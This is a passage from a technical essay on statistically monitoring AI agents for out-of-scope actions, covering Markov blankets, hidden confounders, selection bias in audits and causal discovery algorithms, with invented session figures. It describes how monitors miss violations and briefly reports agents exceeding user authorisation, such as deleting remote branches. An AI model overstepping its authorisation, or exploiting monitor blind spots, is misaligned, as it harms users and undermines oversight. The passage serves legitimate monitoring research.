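Suppose an agent acts outside its scope in 0.1% of runs. A log of 100,000 runs then contains about 100 violations. If the blanket has six binary variables, they have 64 possible combinations of values, with fewer than two violations per combination on average. A monitor cannot estimate 64 separate risks from so few cases. Adding only ordinary runs would barely help, because the number of violations limits the precision.

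Finding the Markov blanket is also difficult. Suppose one of the six variables doubles the risk and is present in half of all runs. A test that fixes no other variables compares about 67 violations in runs with the variable to 33 in runs without it, and at a 5% significance level it detects the difference about 91% of the time. If the test fixes the other five variables, the same 100 violations are spread over 32 groups, about three in each. A test that adds up the squared differences across these groups, as the mechanism test does, detects the effect only about 36% of the time, and even that figure relies on an approximation that is poor for such small counts. Averaging five violations per combination of the six variables would take 320,000 runs, and each further binary variable would double that number.

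Algorithms that fix few variables at once, such as HITON-MB, are therefore better suited to rare outcomes. The operator could also fit a logistic regression, which in its simplest form needs seven numbers instead of 64, one coefficient for each variable and a constant. This assumes that each variable multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor whatever the values of the others. The assumption fails for N in the running example. Without an anomaly in the log, the risk is about 0.28% with or without a network fault. With an anomaly, it is 53% if there is no fault and 2% if there is one. The operator would have to suspect that the combination of L and N matters and add a term for it.

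Causal directions are harder to learn than Markov blankets. In the running example, the collider at T can be detected only if A and W are associated conditional on T. Because approval reduces the risk fourfold at either level of permission, A and W remain exactly independent among sessions with a violation. They are associated only among sessions without one, and very weakly. In 100,000 sessions, 1,375 of them with a violation, the association is 2.2 standard errors. The operator would need about 340,000 sessions to reach four standard errors.

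Some algorithms infer the collider from the independence of A and W when T is not held fixed, but this has the same problem, because T is so rare that it would give A and W an equally weak association if it were their common cause instead of their common effect. The order of events is much better evidence. Companies set approval and permissions before the agent acts, so neither can be an effect of what the agent does later in the same session.

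### Test errors and near-copies

A single pass through 200 irrelevant variables at a 5% significance level would add about ten of them to the blanket by chance. As with alarms, a stricter level reduces these errors but misses more variables that do belong. *Learning LWF Chain Graphs* mentions a variant of IAMB that instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that do not belong.

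One error can also lead to others, because each result affects which variables later tests hold fixed. *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* describes such cascades in Grow-Shrink. In the running example, an algorithm that misses L will also miss N, since N is associated with T only when L is fixed. Directions can be wrong even with plenty of data. In one simulated network of 25 variables, Margaritis and Thrun's method got the direction of three arrows wrong after learning from 20,000 records. An operator can get some idea of how reliable a result is by repeating the search on random halves of the log and seeing which variables and arrows recur.

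The tests can miss a relation entirely when faithfulness is violated. Suppose an agent oversteps mainly when two permission settings disagree, and each setting is on in half of all sessions, independently of the other. Neither setting alone is associated with T, so Grow-Shrink adds neither, although together they predict T well. Pellet and Elisseeff give a similar example in which each variable is a function of all the others but any two are independent, so current test-based algorithms return an empty graph.

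Variables that nearly duplicate each other make the blanket hard to identify. Margaritis and Thrun note that the smallest blanket may not be unique when two variables are equal. Suppose the log also records the type of access token, which matches write permission in 99.9% of sessions. The two fields then differ in only 100 of 100,000 sessions. About half of those 100 have write permission, and at the usual risk they would contain one or two violations, which is too few to determine whether permission or token type belongs in the blanket. Either field works equally well for prediction, but changing the token type would not reduce the risk.

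A variable that nearly duplicates the target can hide the target's causes. Suppose staff open an incident ticket after 99% of violations and at no other time. Only about 14 of the 1,375 violations then have no ticket. Once an algorithm conditions on the ticket, it has almost no data left to detect the effects of approval and permission, so it may return the ticket alone as the blanket. The resulting monitor would look extremely accurate but could raise an alarm only after staff had found the violation. The operator should remove any field that people fill in once they know the outcome.

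### Whether a learned blanket improves prediction

In theory, a model that uses only the blanket loses no information about the target. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested whether using only the blanket helps in practice. They generated 3,450 prediction tasks from random causal graphs, each with 1,000 records and between 40 and 1,000 candidate variables. They trained six kinds of model on every task, once with all the variables and once with only the true blanket, which they knew because they had built the graphs.

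Using the true blanket usually reduced prediction error, but the size of the reduction depended on the model. The median reduction was 35% for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but keeps every variable, and 24% for a neural network. It was 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN, two models pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. It was only 4% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 2% for LASSO, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Both of these already leave out many irrelevant variables. The benefit was small for tables with fewer than 200 variables and grew as the number of variables and the share of redundant ones increased.

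Wan and colleagues explain the benefit using ordinary linear regression. With n records, p variables and noise variance σ², estimating the coefficients adds about σ²p ÷ (n − p − 1) to the squared error. If the blanket contains 10 of 200 variables, using only the blanket reduces the squared error by 24% of the noise variance with 1,000 records, but by only 0.2% with 100,000. A monitor with 100,000 sessions but only 100 violations is probably closer to the 1,000-record case, because the number of violations limits what it can learn.

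In practice, an operator has to estimate the blanket, and the results were much worse when it was estimated. Wan and colleagues tried Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and GES, which searches for the whole graph that best fits the data. GES finished only 9.4% of tasks with 80 variables and none with 100. The other two reached only about 200 variables within the computing limit, so they did not run on the larger tasks, where the true blanket helps most.

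With 40 variables, Grow-Shrink's blankets beat the full set of variables in 49% of tasks for both ridge regression and XGBoost, and in 21% for TabPFN. Grow-Shrink did better with 200 variables, winning in 98.9% of tasks for ridge regression and 77.9% for XGBoost, but only 37.4% for TabPFN. HITON-MB's blankets beat the full set in at most 5% of tasks for TabPFN at any size.

Wan and colleagues give three reasons for the failures:

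- The algorithms try to recover the causal structure, which is a different goal from accurate prediction.
- Leaving out a member of the blanket usually costs more than adding an irrelevant variable. An extra variable adds noise that shrinks as data accumulate, but a missing one can lose information that no amount of data restores. At 40 variables, HITON-MB found only 43% of the true members, although 76% of those it chose were correct.
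- The exact blanket is only one of many sets that beat using everything. Any set that contains the whole blanket keeps all the information.

The second reason applies strongly to co-parents. Using only the variables directly connected to the target can leave them out, and when Wan and colleagues did this, ridge regression and TabPFN predicted clearly worse than with the true blanket. A monitor that discarded N would have the same problem.

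For an operator who only wants to predict which sessions contain a violation, these results favour starting with all the variables available at prediction time and a model that ignores irrelevant ones, such as LASSO or XGBoost. The operator can then try a learned blanket and keep it only if it predicts better on sessions that neither model has seen. Using more variables does not multiply false alarms here, because the monitor computes one risk per session. The earlier argument for watching few variables concerned testing each variable separately for a change.

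The study used only synthetic tasks with numerical targets, not rare yes-or-no outcomes, and the same causal model generated the training and test data. The study therefore does not show whether using a small set of variables makes predictions more reliable after a deployment changes. The results also do not affect the other reason for learning the structure around the target, which is to find out what mechanism changed and what to repair.

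### Evidence from microservices

The closest large-scale tests on real software come from fault diagnosis in microservice applications, which are made up of many small services that call one another. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) evaluated nine methods for learning causal graphs and 21 for finding the root cause of a failure.

The graph-learning methods were tested on simulated data from known graphs. Each result was scored by F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect result. The best method on each dataset scored between 0.36 and 0.54 with 10 variables and between 0.30 and 0.38 with 50. Ignoring the arrows' directions raised the best scores to between 0.59 and 0.76 with 10 variables and to just under 0.5 with 50. Finding which variables are connected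 was easier than finding which affects which, but neither worked well on the larger graphs. More data often helped. On one dataset with 10 variables, the FCI method's score rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the number of records grew from 125 to 4,000.

To test how well each method found root causes, Pham and colleagues injected faults such as excessive processor use, memory leaks and network delays into three demonstration applications. Each method ranked the services by how likely they were to be the source. Its score was the share of failures in which the true source was among its top k services, averaged over k from one to five.

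The largest application, Train Ticket, has 64 services and 212 recorded metrics. For processor faults there, random guessing scored 0.07, and so did a common approach that learns a graph with the PC algorithm and ranks services with PageRank. CIRCA, which checks whether each metric still follows its earlier relation to its parents, scored 0.66 with a graph learned by PC. But BARO, which uses no graph and measures how far each metric has moved from its normal range, scored 0.90. CIRCA took about an hour per failure on this system, and BARO took about a hundredth of a second.

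These scores were measured with each method given the exact time the failure began. When that time was one minute too late, CIRCA's score fell to zero, while BARO's fell only to 0.81. A late alarm from the monitor could therefore make a causal diagnosis useless.

The benchmark also does not test the effect of hidden confounders in a controlled way. Many of the methods, including PC, assume that nothing important is missing, though FCI allows for unrecorded common causes. The simulated datasets meet that assumption because they contain every variable in the graph, so the low scores on them arose under favourable conditions. Some causes may have gone unrecorded in the real applications, but Pham and colleagues did not vary this.

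*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) repeats this evaluation and describes RCAEval, a public benchmark for comparing such methods. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses RCAEval's implementations to compare a new method, RCA-DCM, with five earlier ones. For each variable, RCA-DCM trains neural networks to reproduce the data from before and after the failure while keeping that variable's mechanism the same in both. The worse the fit, the more likely the mechanism changed.

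RCA-DCM ranked the right service first in 88% of 125 failures in Sock Shop, a demonstration shop. NSigma and BARO, which use no graph, did so in 75% and 74% of cases, and CIRCA in 65%. On 125 failures in Online Boutique, another demonstration shop, RCA-DCM reached 78%, but its lead over NSigma (70%) and the graph-based method RCG (71%) was not statistically significant. These results come from RCA-DCM's developers and do not include Train Ticket, the system on which most causal methods had struggled.

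Rahman and colleagues also show how methods without a graph can fail. In simulations without hidden confounders, they used faults that grew as they spread, so a downstream variable often changed more than a true source. With 10 variables, BARO and NSigma ranked all the true sources at the top in only 14% of cases, compared with 54% for RCA-DCM and 28% to 36% for the three other methods. In the running example, a small rise in overstepping could produce a large rise in log anomalies, and ranking variables by size of change would wrongly identify the log as the source.

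In the shop tests, Rahman and colleagues gave RCA-DCM a crude causal graph rather than having it learn one. In this graph, all the other services affect the one under test, and a single hidden cause affects them all. The method's better results show progress in locating faults, but they are not evidence that algorithms have become better at learning graphs from logs. An operator of AI agents usually knows how approval, permissions and logging are connected, so it makes sense to draw the causal arrows between them first and then use the data to test the independences those arrows imply.

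## What an unrecorded common cause does to a local monitor

Some tasks give an agent more opportunity to overstep than others. Let R be the riskiness of a task, which is either risky or ordinary. Staff switch approval on more often for risky tasks, and the agent acts outside its scope more often on them, but nobody logs R. This makes R a hidden confounder of approval (A) and overstepping (T), and the graph gains two arrows:

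C → A → T ← W ← D, A ← R → T, and T → L ← N

The invented figures below replace the earlier approval figures. They describe sessions with the same permissions, so W does not affect them. Half of all tasks are risky.

| | Share of sessions with approval on | Risk of T, approval off | Risk of T, approval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky task | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| Ordinary task | 20% | 2% | 1% |

### Prediction while nothing changes

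Risky tasks make up 80% of the sessions with approval on, so the risk in those sessions is 0.8 · 6% + 0.2 · 1% = 5.0%. They make up only 20% of the sessions with approval off, where the risk is 0.2 · 10% + 0.8 · 2% = 3.6%. Both figures are correct, and an operator can get them from the logs without knowing that R exists. A monitor that uses them to choose sessions for review makes no systematic error. It would choose better if it could observe R, because the risk ranges from 1% to 10% depending on R and approval.

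These predictions stay correct only under a condition, which the general formula makes clear:

P(T | A = a) = Σ_r P(T | A = a, R = r) · P(R = r | A = a)

The first factor is the agent's behaviour. The second depends on how many tasks are risky and on how staff decide which sessions need approval. The prediction holds as long as the agent, the mix of tasks and the approval policy all stay the same. Reviewing a session after it has ended changes none of these, but switching approval on because of a prediction changes the policy, and the prediction may then be wrong.

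### The blanket grows

Without R, the compliance rule (C) was independent of the outcome (T) given A and W. R adds a second path from C to T, C → A ← R → T. Approval (A) is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path. The monitor has to hold A fixed because A is a direct cause of T, so C enters the blanket.

Suppose half of all sessions fall under the rule, and the rule raises the share of sessions with approval by 20 percentage points: from 70% to 90% for risky tasks, and from 10% to 30% for ordinary ones. The risks in the logs are then:

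| | Under the rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Approval off | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The risk is lower under the rule in both rows, although the rule affects T only through approval. Without the rule, staff who switch approval on usually do so because the task is risky. Under the rule, approval is more routine, so it is weaker evidence that the task is risky. A session without approval despite the rule is very probably an ordinary one.

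The monitor should include C when predicting R, because C now carries information about R. But a manager who mistakes C for a direct cause might conclude from the lower row that the rule keeps agents in scope even without approval, and that the company could keep the written rule and drop the approval step. Switching approval off everywhere would give a risk of 6.0%, not 3.0%.

The check for broken independences described earlier would detect this link between C and T, given enough data. In 100,000 sessions with exactly these rates, the squared differences add up to 46, far above the threshold of 13.8 for two squares at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. In 10,000 sessions they add up to less than 5, so the test would usually miss the link. A learned blanket may therefore grow as the logs get longer, even when the system stays the same.

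Every recorded variable that directly affects approval enters the blanket in the same way, so if ten settings did, all ten would enter. If R also affected write permission, the customer's plan (D) would enter through W, and the blanket would contain all six other recorded variables. The number of combinations of values would rise from 16 to 64, and the monitor would no longer be local. Li and colleagues give a general definition of the blanket that also covers longer chains of variables linked by hidden causes.

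### Advice reverses

The logs show a risk of 5.0% with approval and 3.6% without. A company that took this as the effect of approval would switch it off. But approval reduces the risk for both kinds of task, and the comparison misleads for the same reason as in the earlier example where write permission affected approval. If R were on record, the adjustment formula would give the true effect:

P(T | do(A = on)) = ½ · 6% + ½ · 1% = 3.5%

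P(T | do(A = off)) = ½ · 10% + ½ · 2% = 6.0%

Switching approval on everywhere would therefore prevent 25 violations per 1,000 sessions compared with switching it off everywhere.

More data would not correct the mistake. With 100,000 sessions, the observed difference of 1.4 percentage points is about 11 standard errors, which looks conclusive. Adjusting for C, the only recorded variable that helps explain approval, makes the error slightly worse, raising the apparent harm of approval from 1.4 to about 1.6 points.

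The direction of the error depends on how staff use approval. In a sample of tool calls that Anthropic analyzed, human involvement was less common on complex tasks. The Decoder gives editing a line of code as an example of a simple task and finding unknown security flaws as an example of a complex one. Suppose staff followed that pattern here and turned approval on in 20% of risky sessions and 80% of ordinary ones. In the logs, the risk would be 2.0% with approval and 8.4% without, so approval would seem to prevent 64 violations per 1,000 sessions instead of 25.

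In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds in every group reverses when the groups are pooled. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) simulated this with one input, one outcome and a hidden cause of both. The outcome rose with the input in every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a falling line. Three methods designed to handle changes between environments had a similar problem. Adding each environment's summary statistics, such as the mean of the input, recovered the correct direction.

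An operator who cannot record R has to estimate the effect of approval another way, such as by using an instrument (a variable that affects T only through approval) or by calculating bounds on the effect.

### A false change in the agent

Suppose customers start to give the agent harder work, and the share of risky tasks rises from 50% to 80%. The agent's risk for each kind of task is unchanged, and staff follow the same policy on approval. The logs now show:

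| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with approval on | 50% | 68% |
| Risk with approval on | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Risk with approval off | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Overall risk | 4.3% | 5.8% |

With 10,000 sessions in each period, the squared differences in the mechanism test add up to 26, above the threshold of 13.8, so the monitor reports a change in P(T | A). Attribution makes the diagnosis worse, because the Shapley method of Budhathoki and colleagues would assign 1.4 of the 1.5 points of extra risk to the target's mechanism and only 0.1 to the wider use of approval. The engineers would look for a fault in an agent that has not changed.

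The monitor can also miss a real change in the agent's behavior. Suppose the share of risky tasks falls to 20% while the agent becomes 45% more likely to overstep in every kind of session. The logged rates of overstepping would be 5.1% with approval and 3.6% without, almost the same as before, so the test would probably not detect the change.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call such a change "confounder drift". In their medical example, which has the same structure as the approval step, patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change, even though the treatment works as before at any given severity. Barboza and colleagues prove that the risk under intervention, P(T | do(A), R) in the running example,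 stays the same for each value of the confounder, and they note that the average effect changes. In the running example, the average benefit of approval grows from 2.5 to 3.4 points because more of the tasks are ones where approval prevents many violations.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) gives a linear version, in which a variable equals α times a hidden cause plus γ times a recorded cause, plus noise. If the mean of the hidden cause rises by δ, the variable's mean rises by αδ for every value of the recorded cause, although neither coefficient has changed.

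A change in the approval policy can also cause a false alarm. If the company started assigning approval at random, the observed risks would become 3.5% with approval and 6.0% without, even though the agent and tasks were the same. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in hospitals in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. The hospitals' models predict what would happen to patients without extra treatment, but clinicians treat the patients with high predicted risk, which changes their outcomes. A hospital can avoid this problem by monitoring only the untreated patients, who correspond to sessions without approval.

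Feng and colleagues show that such a monitor remains valid if nothing unrecorded affects both the decision to treat and the outcome. They show that it also remains valid with a hidden confounder if the resulting bias stays constant over time, because the bias then cancels out when the hospital compares two periods. In the running example, the bias is the gap between the 3.6% observed without approval and the 6.0% that would occur if approval were off everywhere. Random assignment reduces this gap to zero, which the monitor would wrongly report as a rise in risk.

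Constant bias is a strong assumption, because clinicians' trust in a model changes as they use it. Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was left unchanged, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. One cannot tell from the records how much hidden confounding there was.

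The logs do contain a clue to the cause. When tasks become riskier, approval spreads from 50% to 68% of sessions at the same time as the risk rises, whereas a change in the agent alone would leave approval at 50%. Barboza and colleagues found a similar difference in simulated data streams. Confounder drift changed both the distribution of the inputs and their relation to the target, while a change in the target's mechanism did not change the input distribution. Both reduced the accuracy of a decision tree that learned continuously. The rise in approval does not prove that the tasks changed, because approval may have spread for an unrelated reason in the same month that the agent became worse. Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that when the confounder is hidden, observational data alone cannot establish that the target's mechanism is unchanged.

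### Hidden confounding shift in real data

Reddy and colleagues use the term "hidden confounding shift" for a change in the distribution of a hidden common cause between environments. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) formally states the accompanying assumption that, given the hidden cause, the recorded variables have the same distribution in every environment. Even so, one such change can alter every relation in the logs. In the running example, the rise in risky tasks changes the share of sessions with approval, the overall risk and the risk given approval. The share of violations that had approval also rises, from 58% to 67%.

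To look for this pattern, Reddy and colleagues used eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark. Six cover hospital readmission, food stamps, income, public health insurance, unemployment and diabetes. The other two cover hypertension and students' answers in an online tutoring system. For each dataset, they used mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables, to estimate how much four distributions differ between environments:

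- the inputs
- the outcome
- the inputs given the outcome
- the outcome given the inputs

All four differed in every dataset, which Reddy and colleagues take as a sign of hidden confounding shift.

This evidence does not establish a hidden common cause, because the same pattern would appear if the inputs and the outcome's mechanism had changed separately. Reddy and colleagues also did not measure a confounder, but asked the language model GPT-4o to list plausible ones, such as state economic policies that affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps.

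The estimates also do not fit together. For inputs X, outcome Y and environment E, mutual information must satisfy

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For hospital readmission, the right-hand side is 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078, but the reported left-hand side is 2.032. The shift in the outcome given the inputs, when calculated from the other three estimates, lies between 0.022 and 0.421 across the eight datasets. These values are all positive, so the pattern may still be real, but the reported sizes are not reliable.

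The prediction results do not depend on those estimates. XGBoost, the decision-tree method that did well in the earlier comparison, averaged 85.2% accuracy in its training environments and 77.0% in new ones. IRM, which looks for relations that are stable across environments, reached 71.2% and 64.9%. When Reddy and colleagues gave XGBoost only clear causes of the outcome as inputs, its accuracy in new environments fell to 69.9%. Adding arguable causes raised it to 76.7%, so the remaining inputs contributed little.

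A variable can therefore be worth recording because it carries information about a hidden cause, even if it does not affect the outcome itself. For the office agent, the number of external systems a task involves might serve as an imperfect proxy for R. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* allows different values of the hidden cause to give the same distribution of the proxy, so a change in the hidden cause may leave the proxy unchanged.

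### Auditing only flagged sessions

In the earlier logger example, investigating only sessions with an anomaly made the agent seem to improve even though only the logger had changed. This kind of selection bias can also reverse the apparent effect of approval, even without a hidden confounder.

To separate the two problems, suppose the company assigns approval at random, so that the true risks are 3.5% with approval and 6.0% without. The monitor flags 80% of violations. It also flags 1% of harmless sessions with approval and 5% of those without, because engineers made it more sensitive where no person has checked the work.

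| Per 1,000 sessions | Approval on | Approval off |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 35 | 60 |
| Flagged violations | 28 | 48 |
| Flagged harmless sessions | 10 | 47 |
| Violations as a share of flagged sessions | 74% | 51% |

Among the flagged sessions, approval appears to make violations more common. The flag is a collider, A → flag ← T, and auditing only flagged sessions conditions on it. If harmless sessions were equally likely to be flagged with or without approval, the odds of a violation with approval would be 57% of the odds without it, both among flagged sessions and among all sessions.

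A change in the monitor's settings can also look like a change in the companies. If engineers cut the false-flag rate for sessions without approval from 5% to 1%, the share of audited sessions with approval would rise from 28% to 40%, even though no company had changed its policy. Nanavati and colleagues show more generally that a new selection rule can shift variables upstream of the one that determines selection. By contrast, a shift in a hidden cause usually affects only the variables it directly influences.

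Selection and hidden causes can combine. Li and colleagues describe a gene study in which cells multiply for several generations before anyone measures them. Two genes affect how well a cell survives, so the surviving cells show a link between those genes that was not there before. An unmeasured regulator also affects the second gene and a third. An analyst who ignored both the selection and the regulator could conclude that the first gene influences the other two, when it influences neither.

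Selective auditing is common in work on AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces human approval for some actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore omits violations that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

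SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. The employee reports are a useful second check, but they do not cover violations that neither the monitor nor an employee noticed.

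Missed cases can matter more than false flags. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled, and found 62 misses and 8 false positives. It estimated that the misses caused 91% of the bias in the final result, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. An audit of only the flagged records would have found none of these misses. But the method is imprecise with small audits. In a synthetic test with 400 audited records, it attributed 45% of the bias to misses when the correct share was 12%.

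Checking a few unflagged runs is not enough to show that unflagged runs rarely contain violations. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three AI judges on ten runs each: four that the judge had flagged, three it had not, and three borderline ones. The study describes this as a way to detect serious errors, not to estimate an error rate precisely. Even if all three unflagged runs are harmless, up to 63% of unflagged runs could still contain a violation, at 95% confidence.

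Random selection avoids the bias because the choice of sessions doesn't depend on any variable in the graph. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses it as a baseline for keeping the share of wrong decisions within a limit α. Auditing each decision with probability 1 − α achieves this on average even if the AI system is always wrong, as long as the audits correct every error they find. With a limit of 5%, this means auditing 95% of decisions. An operator who only wants to estimate the risk needs a much smaller random sample of the unflagged sessions, as in the earlier logger example.

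A random audit does not remove the confounding by R. If staff choose approval according to riskiness, a perfect audit recovers the observed risks of 5.0% and 3.6%, which would still lead the operator to the wrong decision about approval. But auditors who read a session can also rate how risky its task was, ideally before they learn whether the agent overstepped. The operator can then adjust for R within the audited sample. With accurate ratings, the operator would need about 7,600 randomly chosen sessions to measure the benefit of approval at four standard errors.

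### Hidden causes in AI deployments

Several factors could be R in a real deployment. The evidence that they are missing from the logs, or that they affect approval, is stronger for some than for others.

An action's riskiness has a documented link to the safeguards applied to it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks shell commands and most other actions, but not edits inside the project folder or actions that only read files. The logs contain some of this information because each tool call has a name, but the risk created by a user's request is harder to record.

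User intent is harder still, because it can be difficult to infer even from the full text of a session. Anthropic reports that an agent asked to clean up old branches set out to delete remote copies that the user may have wanted to keep. Intent determines whether an action like this is a violation. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's earlier words amounted to consent. Intent may also affect approval, since a user who wants sweeping changes has a reason to switch off the approval prompts.

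Approval fatigue may be another unrecorded common cause. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic says people stop paying close attention over time. Tired users may let more violations through and may also turn approval off.

A model's developer may know little about how a customer has built an agent around it. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic did not try to infer customers' agent architectures. For example, an architecture that routes some work to a second agent could affect both how often a person gives approval and how often the agent oversteps.

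Prompt templates and model updates are also plausible hidden causes. A template instruction to ask before writing could increase approval and reduce overstepping. An unannounced update could make the agent more reliable and so lead customers to relax their approval settings. A limited search found no published case of either confounding a monitor.

| Possible hidden cause | What is documented | What is only plausible |
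|---|---|---|
| Riskiness of the task | It affects which actions receive a check | Logs miss much of it |
| User intent | It determines what is in scope and is hard to read from a session | It affects approval |
| Approval fatigue | Users pay less attention over time | It confounds approval and overstepping |
| Customer's agent architecture | A model developer may not record it | It affects approval and overstepping |
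| Unlogged prompt template | No published case found | The whole link |
| Silent model update | No published case found | The whole link |

An operator who controls the software can easily log the template and model version with every session, although a customer may depend on the model's provider to announce updates. To record intent and riskiness, someone has to judge each session.

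## Learning and checking local structure when some variables are hidden

An operator may suspect that task riskiness (R) affects both approval and overstepping but have no record of R. To reason about the system, the operator needs a graph that contains only recorded variables but shows where a hidden cause may affect them. Ancestral graphs do this with extra marks on their edges.

### Ancestral graphs and their edge marks

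When the data have no selection bias, the marks have a simple meaning. A tail at X, on an edge between X and Y, means that X causes Y, directly or through other variables. An arrowhead at X means that X does not cause Y. An edge can then take two forms:

- X → Y: X causes Y, and Y does not cause X.
- X ↔ Y: neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause.

Selection bias adds a third form, X — Y, which means both variables affect which cases entered the data. If staff audit only flagged sessions, and approval and overstepping both affect whether a session is flagged, the graph for the audited sessions contains A — T and no longer shows which of the two affects the other.

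An ancestral graph has at most one edge between any two variables. If approval (A) affects overstepping (T) and a hidden variable R affects both, the graph shows only A → T, so the arrow alone does not rule out a hidden common cause.

The graphs used here are also maximal, which means that they join any two variables that no set of other recorded variables can make independent. In the running example this adds an arrow from the compliance rule (C) to T. With R hidden, C and T stay associated whether or not the analyst holds approval fixed, as explained earlier, so the graph becomes:

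C → A → T ← W ← D, C → T, and T → L ← N

C → T is correct in the sense that the rule does affect overstepping, but the rule still acts only through approval.

Several ancestral graphs can imply the same independences, and a partial ancestral graph represents all of them. It shows a tail or an arrowhead where they all have the same mark, and a circle where they differ. With unlimited data, the edges at T in the example would be A ∘→ T, C ∘→ T, W ∘→ T and T → L. The edge A ∘→ T means that overstepping does not cause approval, but approval may cause overstepping, share a hidden cause with it, or both.

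### The Markov blanket with hidden causes

A district is a set of variables linked to one another by chains of two-headed arrows. Li and colleagues define the Markov blanket of T in a maximal ancestral graph as the union of four groups:

- T's parents, its children, and any variables joined to it by an edge without arrowheads
- the other parents of its children
- the other members of T's district, and the districts of its children
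- the parents of every variable in those districts

Suppose the log also records how long each session lasts, and that risky tasks take longer. Session length does not affect overstepping, but R affects both, so a two-headed arrow joins them and session length is in T's district. If a busy server also slows sessions down, server load enters the blanket as a parent of session length. A long session is stronger evidence of a risky task when the server is idle, because a busy server could also explain the delay.

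A search that stops two steps from T, as HITON-MB does, can miss variables at the far end of a long district. Total conditioning still works. Li and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, a variable belongs to the blanket exactly when it is associated with T given all the other recorded variables, even when there are hidden causes and selection.

### From FCI to LoCaLS

The standard algorithm for learning partial ancestral graphs is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Spirtes, Meek and Richardson published in 1995. It works on all recorded variables at once:

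1. Join every pair of variables with an edge.
2. Remove an edge if some set of neighbouring variables makes its two ends independent, and store that set.
3. Find colliders. If X and Y are both adjacent to Z but not to each other, and Z was not in the set that separated them, put arrowheads at Z.
4. Search again for separating sets, this time among more distant variables. With hidden causes, the right set can include variables that are adjacent to neither end.
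5. Find the colliders again in the reduced graph, then apply rules that work out further marks from those already known.

If its tests are correct, FCI recovers every mark that can be determined from the independences. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) argue in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* that FCI is fragile with real data because it tries so many separating sets. Suppose two variables are truly adjacent, and each test has a 95% chance of detecting their association. If FCI tries 20 sets and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test misses the association, and a single miss removes the edge. The missing edge can produce wrong arrowheads elsewhere.

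Ramsey and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs fewer, more targeted tests. They compare it with LV-Dumb, a deliberately simple method that does not test for hidden causes and never draws a two-headed arrow. In their simulations, LV-Dumb was often about as accurate as their algorithm. A method can therefore score well on average over all edges and still fail to find the hidden causes, which are what the operator of a monitor is worried about.

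Local methods came later. Yu and colleagues' M3B (2018) finds a Markov blanket when there are hidden causes, but does not recover the causal structure around the target or allow for selection bias. Xie and colleagues (2024) extended local structure learning to hidden causes with an algorithm that Li (2026), in *From Local to Cluster*, calls MMB-by-MMB. That algorithm does not allow for selection bias either. LoCaLS, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, allows for both hidden causes and selection bias.

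### How LoCaLS works

LoCaLS builds up the graph around T one blanket at a time:

1. Start a waiting list that contains only T.
2. Take a variable X from the list and find its blanket.
3. Learn a partial ancestral graph on X and its blanket alone, using FCI or a similar algorithm.
4. Copy into the main graph only the findings that must also hold in the graph of all recorded variables.
5. Apply FCI's orientation rules to the main graph.
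6. Update the list so that it holds the unvisited variables that still have a possible causal path to T. Return to step 2, unless the list is empty or every mark at T is settled.

Step 4 is needed because a graph learned on one blanket can be wrong about the rest of the system. Li and colleagues prove that three kinds of finding are safe to keep: whether X is adjacent to each member of its blanket, colliders at X, and chains of colliders that start at X. The first is safe because if any set of recorded variables separates X from another variable, some subset of X's blanket does too. The other two are safe when the variables on either side of each collider are not adjacent.

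A collider that does not involve X may be spurious. This happens in the running example if we leave R out and make two changes: approval makes companies more willing to grant write permission (A → W), and the customer's plan affects network faults as well as permissions (D → N). D lies outside T's blanket, and leaving it out makes write permission and network faults look directly connected. Approval and network faults are independent until write permission is held fixed, so the local algorithm draws a collider at W, with arrows from A and N. The arrow from N is false because the association between N and W comes from D, which affects both. LoCaLS discards this collider because it does not include T.

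A local graph can also miss a real collider. Suppose instead that the plan (D) affects both approval (A) and write permission (W), and that neither A nor W affects the other. Holding D fixed separates A and W, but D is again outside T's blanket. A and W therefore look adjacent in the local graph, and the collider pattern at T disappears. LoCaLS recovers the collider when it visits A, whose blanket includes D.

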